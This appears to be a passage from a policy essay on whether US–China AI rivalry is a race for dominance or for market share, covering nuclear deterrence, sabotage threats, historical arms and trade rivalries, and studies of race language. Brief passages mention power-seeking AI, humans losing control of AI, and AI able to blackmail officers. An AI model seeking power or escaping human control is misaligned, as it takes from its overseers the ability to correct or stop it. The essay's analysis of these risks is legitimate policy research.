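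The defender can also make the task harder. Decoys are the simplest countermeasure. Fearon cites a 2023 book by Edward Geist, which argues that with enough decoys, no computer may be able to sort out the sensor data. Bombers can stay in the air. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them.

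Fearon and Geist both think such measures suffice against an attack meant to destroy all of a country's retaliatory forces. Fearon worries more that AI might reduce the retaliation an attacker would expect without eliminating it, and that the other side would need time to respond. He doubts that any leader would attack out of the blue for that reason, but in a severe crisis each side might fear that the other was about to attack first.

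### Missile defence

A country that could shoot down nearly every incoming missile would not need to find the launchers, but it would have to detect each launch, work out which objects were warheads, predict their paths and hit them. Fearon considers this even harder than a disarming strike. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel partly in orbit can change course unpredictably, and no amount of intelligence can predict a random turn. Decoys make the warheads harder to identify. If the attacker feared that AI might hijack a missile's communications, it could program the target into the missile before launch and cut contact.

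Nuclear weapons can also be delivered without missiles. Fearon points to smuggled devices and underwater drones released near ports. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

A first strike and an imperfect defence could work together, making the problem somewhat worse than either route alone suggests. If a country has 300 warheads and its rival destroys 90 per cent of them in a surprise attack, then intercepts 90 per cent of the rest, three still get through. Three would probably deter a sane government, but the rival would face far less retaliation than before.

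The countermeasures carry risks too. Bombs hidden in a rival's harbours would restore deterrence, but their discovery could start a war. Missiles that nobody can recall after launch make accidents worse. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore retaliation may be dangerous as well as expensive. So a race for dominance could damage both crisis stability and arms-race stability even if nobody could win it.

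### Cyber attack on command systems

An attacker could try to stop the order to use the weapons instead of destroying them. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers it possible that superintelligence would provide a "wonder weapon" able to override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. The attacker would have to enter those systems, stay hidden and shut them down at the chosen moment.

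Fearon replies that the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. The defender can physically isolate its command networks from other networks and protect the necessary radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Arbel and Tokson likewise doubt that even very advanced AI could neutralise China's deterrent, because many of its nuclear systems are not networked.

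Fearon has no answer to an AI that could quickly brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge. He thinks such powers are fanciful, and adds that policy discussion becomes pointless if we assume AI can do anything physics permits. On that premise, racing would not make sense, because nobody could trust their own government with the result. Rendall and colleagues respond that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They say that asking whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas asking how humans might defeat them. This is a fair objection to confident reassurance, though they do not estimate how likely the danger is.

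Cyber attacks could be dangerous even if they disarmed no one. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems. Fearon sees a possible benefit if both sides have this problem, because neither could be confident that a complicated attack would work. But a state that feared losing contact with its forces might delegate launch decisions to machines. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent, and Rendall and colleagues think such delegation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

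### AI that improves AI

A feedback loop in AI research could upset deterrence because one country might then develop ways of disarming its rival faster than the rival could develop countermeasures. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) consider this speed more important than any particular weapon.

Fearon's countermeasure relies partly on ordinary practical delays. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, trained crews and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree, which gives the defender time to respond. The argument holds while humans run the factories, but Rendall and colleagues note that the loop could extend to making AI hardware, in which case the delay might shrink.

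Arbel and Tokson offer a different reason for calm. They argue that AI knowledge spreads too quickly for a lead to last. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Companies also train models on a competitor's outputs, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has documented distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies involving more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Releasing a model can also reveal the most valuable fact, that an approach works at scale, even if the company keeps its methods secret. OpenAI's first reasoning model did so, and DeepSeek's R1 soon followed.

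Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades. They attribute this to factories, capital and practical know-how, which are much harder to copy than an algorithm. They expect self-improving AI to face diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, which would let followers catch up soon after starting the same process.

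That expectation looks less reliable in late 2026 than it did in May. The heavy use of AI coding agents may be an early sign of the loop. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish such assistance from AI research with no human involvement, which is the runaway process they fear. But AI is taking over a growing share of the research work that people still do.

Faster research also makes a short lag matter more. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of a century's technological progress in a decade, ten times the normal pace. A four-month lag would then equal 40 months of progress at the normal pace. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has raised the possibility of doing a decade's research in a month. At that rate, a four-month lag would equal 40 years of progress.

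Whether the follower catches up depends on the shape of the growth curve. The table shows the leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's, assuming the follower stays four months behind on the same curve.

| Growth in capability | Now | After 6 months | After 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same gain every month (leader starts with 12 months' gains) | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Doubles every 4 months | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
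| Each doubling takes half as long as the last (the first takes 6 months) | 1.3 | 1.7 | 5.0 |

Steady growth erodes the lead, as Arbel and Tokson would expect, while ordinary exponential growth keeps it constant. The lead becomes overwhelming only if doublings keep getting faster, and no physical process can sustain that for long. Copying would also reduce the lead in the worst case. If espionage cut the lag to two months, the last figure in the table would be 3 instead of 5.

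But most of Arbel and Tokson's examples involve published research or products on sale. A government racing for dominance would publish and sell nothing, so its rival would have to rely on espionage. Arbel and Tokson think AI companies are poorly protected against that, and Rendall and colleagues cite *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), among others, for the view that spying could make any lead short-lived. Even so, knowledge probably spreads faster when companies compete for customers than when states compete for dominance, and to that extent each framing helps to make itself true.

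### Whether moving faster could be safer

Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND volume that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals can do. From 1945 to 1962, similar uncertainty about nuclear weapons contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Reaching AGI quickly would leave less time for miscalculation. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and even partial agreement between the two sides' forecasts would give diplomats a basis for negotiation.

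Kreps argues for speed with openness. Kreps assumes that governments can observe test results, the scale of training and the use of computing power, and wants AGI treated as shared infrastructure instead of a secret weapon. A race for dominance would encourage the secrecy that Kreps blames for the danger. Commercial competition fits the argument better because companies advertise what their models can do. Kreps also expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, so the period Kreps wanted to shorten was long.

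Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also contributed to the volume, thinks the speed of AI progress is itself the danger. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. On that timetable, AI could transform states' strategic positions within weeks or months, whereas the superpowers had decades to develop nuclear doctrine, hotlines and habits of negotiation.

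Brundage's evidence of carelessness comes from commercial competition. Companies once held finished models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had only days or weeks to test them. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed for weaker safeguards if competitors weakened theirs. This problem would largely remain if the US and China competed for customers instead of dominance.

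### Threatening to sabotage a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* accepts the premise Fearon rejects, that sole control of superintelligence could undo nuclear deterrence. If so, no major power would wait while a rival built it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect threats of sabotage in any case and want to make them predictable. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and finally to physical strikes. The clearest trigger would be a large group of AI systems designing their successors without human involvement.

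MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say it therefore doesn't matter if the victim cannot identify the saboteur. They also think sabotage is currently feasible, because data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily and most AI companies have lax security.

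Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made perhaps the most damaging objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja report in their reply. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Suppose success is worth 100 and sabotage works 80 per cent of the time. A state that continues can expect 20, and one that stops gets nothing.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project against sabotage is expensive, and that the threat should target only the most dangerous kind of research. The second point can change the result, because a state would do better to comply if it could give up that research and keep an ordinary AI industry worth 40, which sabotage would otherwise also destroy. MAIM therefore seems to work best when states have a healthy commercial market to fall back on. But it also requires them to distinguish commercial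 work from a bid for dominance, which is difficult when coding agents do much of the engineering in both.

Rehman and colleagues also called the threat "unilateral and coercive" and warned that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act, and that bad intelligence would make any such race dangerous. The second reply is true but not very reassuring. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes, and a threat that depends on hard-to-observe progress may produce false alarms.

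David Abecassis, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the trigger might come too late, since self-improving AI could reach superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier triggers. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, breaks the proposal into claims, beginning with the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive lead when the two are only months apart. Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis also question whether governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja think intelligence agencies need little encouragement to spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. That seems right, although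 preparing an attack is a much smaller decision than ordering one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja accordingly discourage states from hardening their projects in ways that would look like a drastic escalation. Frelinger and Mueller instead recommend making the AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it would achieve little. Mazarr also prefers resilience, combined with mutual restraint and assurances, to threats of preventive war.

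The disagreement is hard to resolve because a vulnerable project reassures the rival, while a protected one discourages attack. Mueller, who also wrote a chapter of the RAND volume, says a state cannot maximise both effects. MAIM has another drawback for anyone who prefers the market-share framing, because a government that publicly treats a rival's AI research as possible grounds for attack will struggle to persuade that rival that the contest is about customers.

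### When fear could lead to an attack

An AI race would cause a war that would not otherwise occur only if a government came to want to use force and deterrence then failed to stop it. Mueller thinks people concentrate too much on the motive. States have often feared and hated each other without fighting, and AI does not obviously make deterrence less effective. Mueller attributes major wars in large part to poor decisions by clever and reasonably well-informed leaders. Desperation has also driven some states into disastrous wars, as it did Japan in 1941, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly desperate if they faced a decisive loss in AI.

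How likely they are to feel that way is uncertain. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China would expect its ruling party to lose power, or the country to lose its great-power status, if only the United States had superintelligence. Mueller gives reasons Beijing might be calmer. It could let American companies do the expensive pioneering and then use the technology more effectively, in which case it would want to steal their work rather than destroy it. It might also doubt that Washington could control an AI system built by a private company.

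Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND examined preventive attack in a 2025 working paper on the race for advanced AI. Mueller draws on it to point out that the leader, as well as the follower, might attack, to keep its advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite it, along with Wildeford and Delaney, to support their view that neither power would readily go to war over seemingly harmless research. The danger is therefore greatest when a government sees a large and lasting shift coming, has clear evidence of it, and believes an attack would work and that it could bear the consequences.

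Small attacks come closest to meeting the last condition. Mueller's examples range from hacking and sabotage to the assassination of researchers. A government that thinks it can hide its role has less reason to fear retaliation, although attacks small enough to hide also tend to achieve less. The threat of damage to its own AI industry in return may not deter a country that is already losing, since it would lose something less valuable than what it destroyed.

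A war over Taiwan is a more familiar risk. China claims the island, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. China might attack to deprive American companies of chips, or because it feared that the United States would use its access to them to get further ahead. Fearon notes that American forces in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and that better targeting with AI could help China disable them early in an attack on the island. If war began for other reasons, each country might strike the other's data centres to weaken it.

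The market-share framing would help somewhat by giving both governments less reason to regard access to Taiwan's factories as a matter of survival. The factories would be just as valuable, however, and the political dispute over the island would remain.

### Three dangers, and a problem with reassurance

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race to superintelligence. The United States might lose it. The race might cause a war, partly because AI capabilities are much harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side could believe it would win. Or humans might lose control of the AI, whoever built it first. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

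The third danger changes the value of winning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that America should build a lead so that it could slow down for safety later. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China will not attack in the meantime and that Washington will choose to slow down. Competing for customers would make the first danger bearable and might reduce the second, but it would do much less about the third, which commercial haste could also cause.

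Fearon is more concerned about terrorists and other small groups using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. He thinks the United States and China could share an interest in preventing this, as Washington and Moscow did in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Neither framing of the rivalry draws attention to that interest.

If AI develops gradually, Fearon has the better argument about nuclear deterrence, because defenders have many options and an attacker needs almost everything to work. The argument is weaker if AI rapidly improves itself, because it depends on defenders having time to respond. Nobody can rule out rapid self-improvement, and it becomes harder to dismiss as AI does more of the work in AI research.

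If dominance is possible, describing the competition in calm language may hide a real danger. Fearon's countermeasures take money and years of preparation, and a government that talks only about market share may not pay for protection against a threat it says doesn't exist. Meanwhile, its rival may be preparing for that threat.

If dominance is impossible, alarming language may create a danger that did not exist before. The other side cannot easily check the claims, and in a crisis even an unfounded fear could make it quicker to use force. Arbel and Tokson describe how each country's extra spending would then confirm the other's suspicions. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AI's military potential, but he admits that Washington has fairly little influence over what is said about it. Companies seeking investment have strong reasons to promise a revolution, and Chinese leaders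 can see those promises as well.

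## Historical rivalries over weapons and over markets

American leaders have twice rushed to build nuclear weapons because they thought a rival was further ahead than it was. Commercial rivalry went better in the 1980s, when the United States and Japan ended a bitter dispute over computer chips with a trade agreement. But Britain and Germany were trading heavily with each other when they went to war in 1914, and in 1941 Japan attacked the United States, which had been selling it most of its oil.

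### The German bomb and the missile gap

The scientists who urged Washington to build an atomic bomb, among them Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, feared that Nazi Germany would get one first. Belfield and Ruhl recount in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) that this fear was mistaken. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme. His advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials elsewhere. The Manhattan Project continued regardless. Germany surrendered before the American bomb was ready, and the United States used it on Japan. The Soviet Union, which had stolen many of the project's secrets, tested its own bomb in 1949.

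Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to start in 1942, given how little they knew about the German programme. They needed better intelligence, and calmer language would not have helped them. Even with that intelligence, the project might not have stopped once it was under way. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found papers showing that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed.

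The missile gap is a better test of the strategic-advantage framing because the United States and the Soviet Union were at peace. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The agencies soon lowered the figure but could not agree on a new one.

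The table compares their forecasts with what they later found. The 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The others come from two estimates that the US State Department has since published, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) and *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963).

| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | In 1963 |
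|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | 50 | 250 |
| Other agencies, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Estimate of October 1963 | 4 | 105–120 |

The last row leaves out launchers at the Soviet test range. The 1961 estimate gave a range of 10 to 25 Soviet missiles, though Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner quoted by Belfield and Ruhl, recalled that it counted "exactly four". The agencies appear to have settled on four later.

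Part of the error came from Soviet secrecy. The agencies could not see most of the country until satellite photographs became available, and they reasoned that a lack of evidence did not prove a lack of missiles. But they also expected Moscow to want a large force quickly. One *National Intelligence Estimate* from the period called it "a crucial question" whether Soviet leaders thought they could gain enough of an advantage in 1961 to "impose their will". The analysts concluded that 1961 would be Moscow's best opportunity, and their forecasts assumed that Moscow would try to take it. Their belief in a decisive advantage therefore helped to inflate their missile estimates, which then seemed to confirm the danger.

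Self-interest also inflated American estimates of Soviet missile strength. Bird and Bird note in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study published by the CIA, that the largest exaggerations came from the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a big Soviet threat because it would operate most of America's own missiles.

After the Soviet successes of 1957, Washington started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. By 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman launchers on land and 656 Polaris launchers on submarines, according to a speech on mutual deterrence that year by Robert McNamara, the defence secretary. Most of this build-up came after the September 1961 estimate had shown that the gap was imaginary, so the false belief in a gap cannot explain all of it. McNamara justified large forces by the need to prepare for "a worst plausible case", which does not require believing that the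 rival is ahead.

The supposed missile gap did not lead either side to attack, even though American analysts expected a period of dangerous weakness. It did more harm to arms-race stability. The real gap, which favoured the United States, may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. In 1961 the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of which could reach Europe but not America. Khrushchev sent such missiles to Cuba in 1962, and many historians think he was partly trying to make up for his shortage of ICBMs.

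### American and Japanese chipmakers

At the end of the 1970s, American companies had more than 60 per cent of the world chip market and Japanese companies less than 30 per cent. By mid-1985 each had about 45 per cent (Irwin 1996, *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*). The change was greatest in DRAMs, the standard memory chips in computers, where the American share fell from 70 per cent in 1978 to 20 per cent in 1986 while the Japanese share rose from under 30 per cent to 75 per cent.

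American chipmakers believed Japan was keeping its market closed and selling chips abroad below cost. They pointed out that they had 55 per cent of the European market but only 11 per cent of Japan's. Economists in the Reagan administration were not persuaded, because the industry could not name any current Japanese policy that kept imports out. Falling demand accounted for about three-quarters of the revenue American chip companies lost in 1985, and Japanese companies were losing money too.

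In July 1986 Japan agreed to stop selling semiconductors below cost and to help foreign companies win 20 per cent of its semiconductor market within five years. The following March, President Reagan declared that Japan had broken the agreement and announced tariffs of 100 per cent on $300 million of its exports. No post-war president had retaliated against Japan in this way before. In 1991 the two governments dropped the pricing rules but kept the 20 per cent target, which foreign companies reached at the end of 1992.

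The US–Japan semiconductor dispute is good evidence that rivals can divide a market. The two governments argued for years over a percentage of market share and eventually agreed on one, although the settlement was not very good for the United States. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, finds that the minimum prices hurt American industry more than Japanese industry. Japanese companies made about 90 per cent of memory chips, so they collected most of the extra profit.

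But the alliance did much to contain the dispute. The CIA and a Pentagon advisory board worried about depending on foreign chips. The Pentagon itself stayed neutral, partly because some of its officials wanted cheap Japanese components and good relations with an important ally, and the National Security Council opposed action against Japan. Both would probably have supported action if Japan had been an adversary. Japan also relied on American forces for its defence, so there was no military rivalry for the commercial one to make worse.

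### Relative gains

Washington's anger at losing ground to an ally suggests that governments are not always content with a profitable share. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states care about relative gains because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. Grieco expressed the value of a deal to a state as

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*),

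where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's and *k* is how much it minds the gap. Suppose a deal gives one country 3 and its partner 5. The deal is worth 1 to the first country if *k* = 1 but −1 if *k* = 2, in which case it turns down a deal that would have made it richer. Grieco expected *k* to be smaller between allies than between adversaries. If so, Washington might reject terms from China that it would have accepted from Japan.

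Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that this problem shrinks quickly as the number of states grows. If the first country compares itself with four others, and only its partner gains from the deal, the four gain an average of 1.25, which is less than the first country's gain of 3. Refusing the deal would then be a mistake even on relative grounds. Snidal accepted that relative gains matter more when there are only two important states, so his reply is weaker for AI, where the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else.

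In another reply, Robert Powell argued in 1991 that a rival's gains are threatening if the rival can use them in a war. If war would be too damaging for either side to fight, a state can accept its rival gaining more. On this view, nuclear deterrence, where it holds, makes a market easier to share.

### Britain and Germany before 1914

Britain and Germany were commercial rivals without an alliance to restrain them. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from 22.9 per cent in 1880 to 13.6 per cent in 1913, while Germany's rose from 8.5 to 14.8 per cent. A popular British book of 1896, *Made in Germany*, warned that German goods were driving out British ones. But the two countries also traded heavily with each other, and by 1913 Britain was Germany's largest export market.

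The German navy alarmed British leaders more than German goods did. In 1909 the Admiralty feared that Germany was secretly speeding up construction and might have 17 modern battleships by 1912. The Admiralty asked for six new British ships, but ministers who were worried about the cost offered four. After a public outcry, the government ordered eight. Winston Churchill, who had opposed the larger number, later wrote that the secret German ships had never existed.

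Britain kept its naval lead, and by 1912 Germany was shifting its attention back to its army. War began two years later when Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, and it spread through the alliances. Britain joined after Germany invaded Belgium, largely because it feared German control of the continent. Historians disagree about how much the naval race contributed to the war, but few blame commercial competition.

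The trade rivalry and the arms race were connected, so a supporter of the market-share framing cannot easily argue that the first was tolerable and only the second was not. The German Navy Law of 1900 justified a large battle fleet by the need to protect the country's sea trade and colonies, and industrial growth helped pay for it. In 1907 the British diplomat Eyre Crowe argued in an influential memorandum that Germany's growing power would be just as dangerous whether or not it was deliberately seeking dominance. An official who reasons this way will not be much reassured to hear that a rival is only seeking market share.

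### Japan's oil and the expectation of future trade

In 1941 Japan bought roughly four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July its troops moved into southern Indochina, and President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets. American officials then refused to release money for oil, which turned the freeze into an embargo. The British and Dutch also stopped selling oil to Japan. Japan had enough oil for perhaps two years, and Washington wanted it to withdraw from China before trade resumed. Japan's leaders decided instead to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies and to attack the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to protect that advance.

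Japan's leaders were not badly mistaken about their situation, unlike the Americans in 1957. Their oil was running out, and naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength in late 1941 to 30 per cent by 1944. Many of them thought they would probably lose the war, as Benjamin Fordham notes in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*. They went to war anyway, and Japan surrendered in 1945. American officials made the more serious misjudgement in the summer of 1941, when many of them expected economic pressure to restrain Japan.

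The political scientist Dale Copeland explains cases like this one in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the subject of the roundtable. Liberals hold that trade prevents war by making war more expensive, and realists hold that trade makes states vulnerable and therefore aggressive. Copeland argues that either view can be right, depending on whether the more dependent state expects trade to continue. Hu (2021) observes in a review from Peking University that this argument connects the study of trade with the study of preventive war.

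For example, suppose that trade is worth 10 a year to a country while it lasts, but that a cut-off would cost the country 20 a year because its factories have come to rely on imports. If the country thinks trade will continue with probability *q*, it expects

10*q* − 20(1 − *q*) = 30*q* − 20.

This comes to 7 a year at 90 per cent confidence and −5 at 50 per cent. A country that expected a war to leave it 3 a year worse off would keep the peace in the first case but might fight in the second, even though it was buying the same amount in both.

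This is a serious objection to any simple version of the market-share argument. The more chips and models a country sells to a rival, the more it would hurt the rival to lose them. If the rival also thinks its supplier may stop selling, and American controls on AI chips give China reason to think so, more trade could make the relationship less stable.

Copeland examined 40 periods of crisis and war between great powers from 1790 to 1991 and reported support for the theory in 86.7 per cent of the relevant cases. Fordham is not convinced, because a study limited to crises, wars and the years before them leaves out rivals that stayed at peace, and could easily miss cases in which trade prevented a conflict. Fordham also thinks Copeland dismisses domestic politics too quickly. Assassinations had helped decide who governed Japan by 1941, and other leaders might have given up Japan's position in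 China rather than fight.

Monteiro and Debs (2018) object in *An Economic Theory of War* that work of this kind does not trace expectations about trade to objective features of the international system. This gap leaves room for an argument for the market-share framing. If governments judge the future of trade partly by what their suppliers say, a supplier that consistently describes AI as something to sell might make its customers less fearful. It would also have to keep selling during disputes, when customers would find out whether it meant what it said.

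### Suppliers that use dependence as a weapon

A state can also benefit from being the supplier others depend on. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, point out that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can use it to gather information about the hub's users or to shut out an adversary. The United States has done both with SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks. It obtained payment data after the September 2001 attacks, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

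For AI, this means that market success could itself create a strategic advantage. If most of the world used one country's chips and models, that country would control a hub, and its rival would have reason to worry even if the leader had not planned to use that control.

Such power seems to have limits. A threatened state can look for other suppliers or build its own industry, and Farrell and Newman's *Introducing a New Paper on Weaponized Interdependence* describes China and Russia as already thinking about how to protect themselves from coercion. A supplier also hurts itself when it cuts off customers. In *Planning Armageddon* (2012), the historian Nicholas Lambert argues that Britain planned to use its dominance of shipping, finance and telegraph cables to wreck the German economy at the start of a war. By his account, the government soon backed away from the plan in 1914 because the damage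 was spreading to British and American businesses.

Japan could hope to capture oilfields and use them, but a captured chip factory would be worth much less because it needs a steady supply of foreign machines, parts and expertise. That removes one motive for conquest, though a state might still want to destroy a factory it could not use.

### Comparing the cases

The five rivalries differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of framing.

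| Case | Relationship | Nuclear weapons | Trade between the two | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | At war | Neither | Almost none | Only the United States built a bomb |
| Missile gap | Adversaries | Both | Very little | Build-up without war |
| US–Japan chips | Allies | United States only | Large in both directions | Trade agreement |
| Britain and Germany | Rivals in opposing blocs | Neither | Large in both directions | Naval race, then war |
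| Japan's oil | Adversaries | Neither | Japan heavily dependent | War |

The two rivalries that began in peacetime and ended in war came before nuclear weapons, and the two that stayed peaceful came after them. Nuclear deterrence and the American–Japanese alliance could therefore explain these outcomes without any reference to how the competition was framed. The cases are more useful for ruling out strong claims, since heavy trade did not prevent war in 1914 and the fear of a decisive Soviet advantage did not cause one around 1960.

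Law & Liberty's *Trade Expectations and the Outbreak of Wars*, a review of Copeland's book, notes that few wars have been fought ostensibly for market share, which gives the market-share framing some support. Japan went to war in 1941 over access to supplies rather than lost customers. But when a company's customers cannot easily replace its product, its market share measures their dependence, so the distinction between losing supplies and losing customers may not hold for the most advanced chips.

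Famous cases are also a biased sample, because people remember the rivalries that ended dramatically. As an example of what Copeland leaves out, Fordham cites relations between Britain and the United States after their 1895–96 dispute over Venezuela's border. The United States was overtaking Britain economically, and the two had neither nuclear weapons nor a formal alliance, yet they stayed at peace. Trade may have helped, but so did Britain's willingness to give way in the Americas while it worried about Germany. None of these cases involves two nuclear-armed adversaries that trade heavily and compete for the same customers, as the United States and China now do.

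## Research on race language and its effects

Past rivalries cannot show whether the words leaders use change what they do. To try to isolate the effect of language, some researchers have counted how often people describe AI as a race and traced who does it, while others have run experiments in which only the wording changes. The experiments suggest that a label can change how people play a simple game, mostly by changing what they expect the other player to do. But no published experiment appears to compare the market-share and strategic-advantage framings, and the closest results do not favour commercial language.

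### How common race language is

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, made the first large counts of race language. Its paper *Mainframes* (2020) searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019 for descriptions of AI development as a race between countries or companies, and sorted these descriptions by purpose. Most of the articles used the idea of a race to explain events, but a growing share used it to call for change or criticised it. In the United States, the calls for change came most often from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

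For *Contending Frames* (2021), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI and counted how many used each of four ways of describing it.

| Description of AI | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
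| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Competition was by far the most common of the four, but more than 97 per cent of the articles used none of them. Many were plain financial reporting. The share of AI articles using competition language peaked in 2015 and then levelled off. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that this language became somewhat less common in specialist foreign policy outlets while general outlets converged on it.

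The count mixes the market and strategic framings. The search picked up any article in which "AI" appeared within 20 characters of words such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" or "strategic advantage", so competition between two software companies counted the same as competition between two states. PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, had the most hits. Together with two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it accounted for about 30 per cent of the competition language. AI companies made up 36 per cent of the organisations that these articles mentioned, and American government bodies only 17 per cent. Much of the apparent arms-race language was probably ordinary business news.

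The data also stop in 2020, before ChatGPT and the American controls on AI chips. Later studies are smaller and rely more on close reading. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined 300,000 words by politicians, civil servants, companies, campaigners, academics and members of the public in the EU, Britain and the United States. Industry speakers described AI as a race, or as a journey with a winner, far more consistently than any other group. Campaigners and academics used a mix of images. Stone thinks this is why the public keeps adopting the industry's view of AI.

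Officials seem to have absorbed part of that view. *Looking through a policy window*, an analysis of 63 federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020, found that they rarely used events or statistics to highlight social and ethical problems, and discussed economic and geopolitical problems more. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, uses the term "AI nationalism" for the way that senators and witnesses tied AI to American business, innovation and democracy, which made questioning AI seem like questioning those things too. Standards of evidence at the hearings were also low. One witness valued AI at no less than $14 quadrillion, and participants never settled on a definition of it.

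These studies show that race language was common among influential people, but they can't show that it changed any decision, because those people may have wanted the same policies anyway.

### Who promotes the race, and for what

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, traces the story of a race with China from 2017 to 2025, including who promoted it and what they wanted. Much of Transformer's article on the subject, which Lu wrote, is based on this paper. The paper is a history based on speeches, lobbying documents, contracts and donations rather than word counts, so it is better at showing motives than at showing how typical they were.

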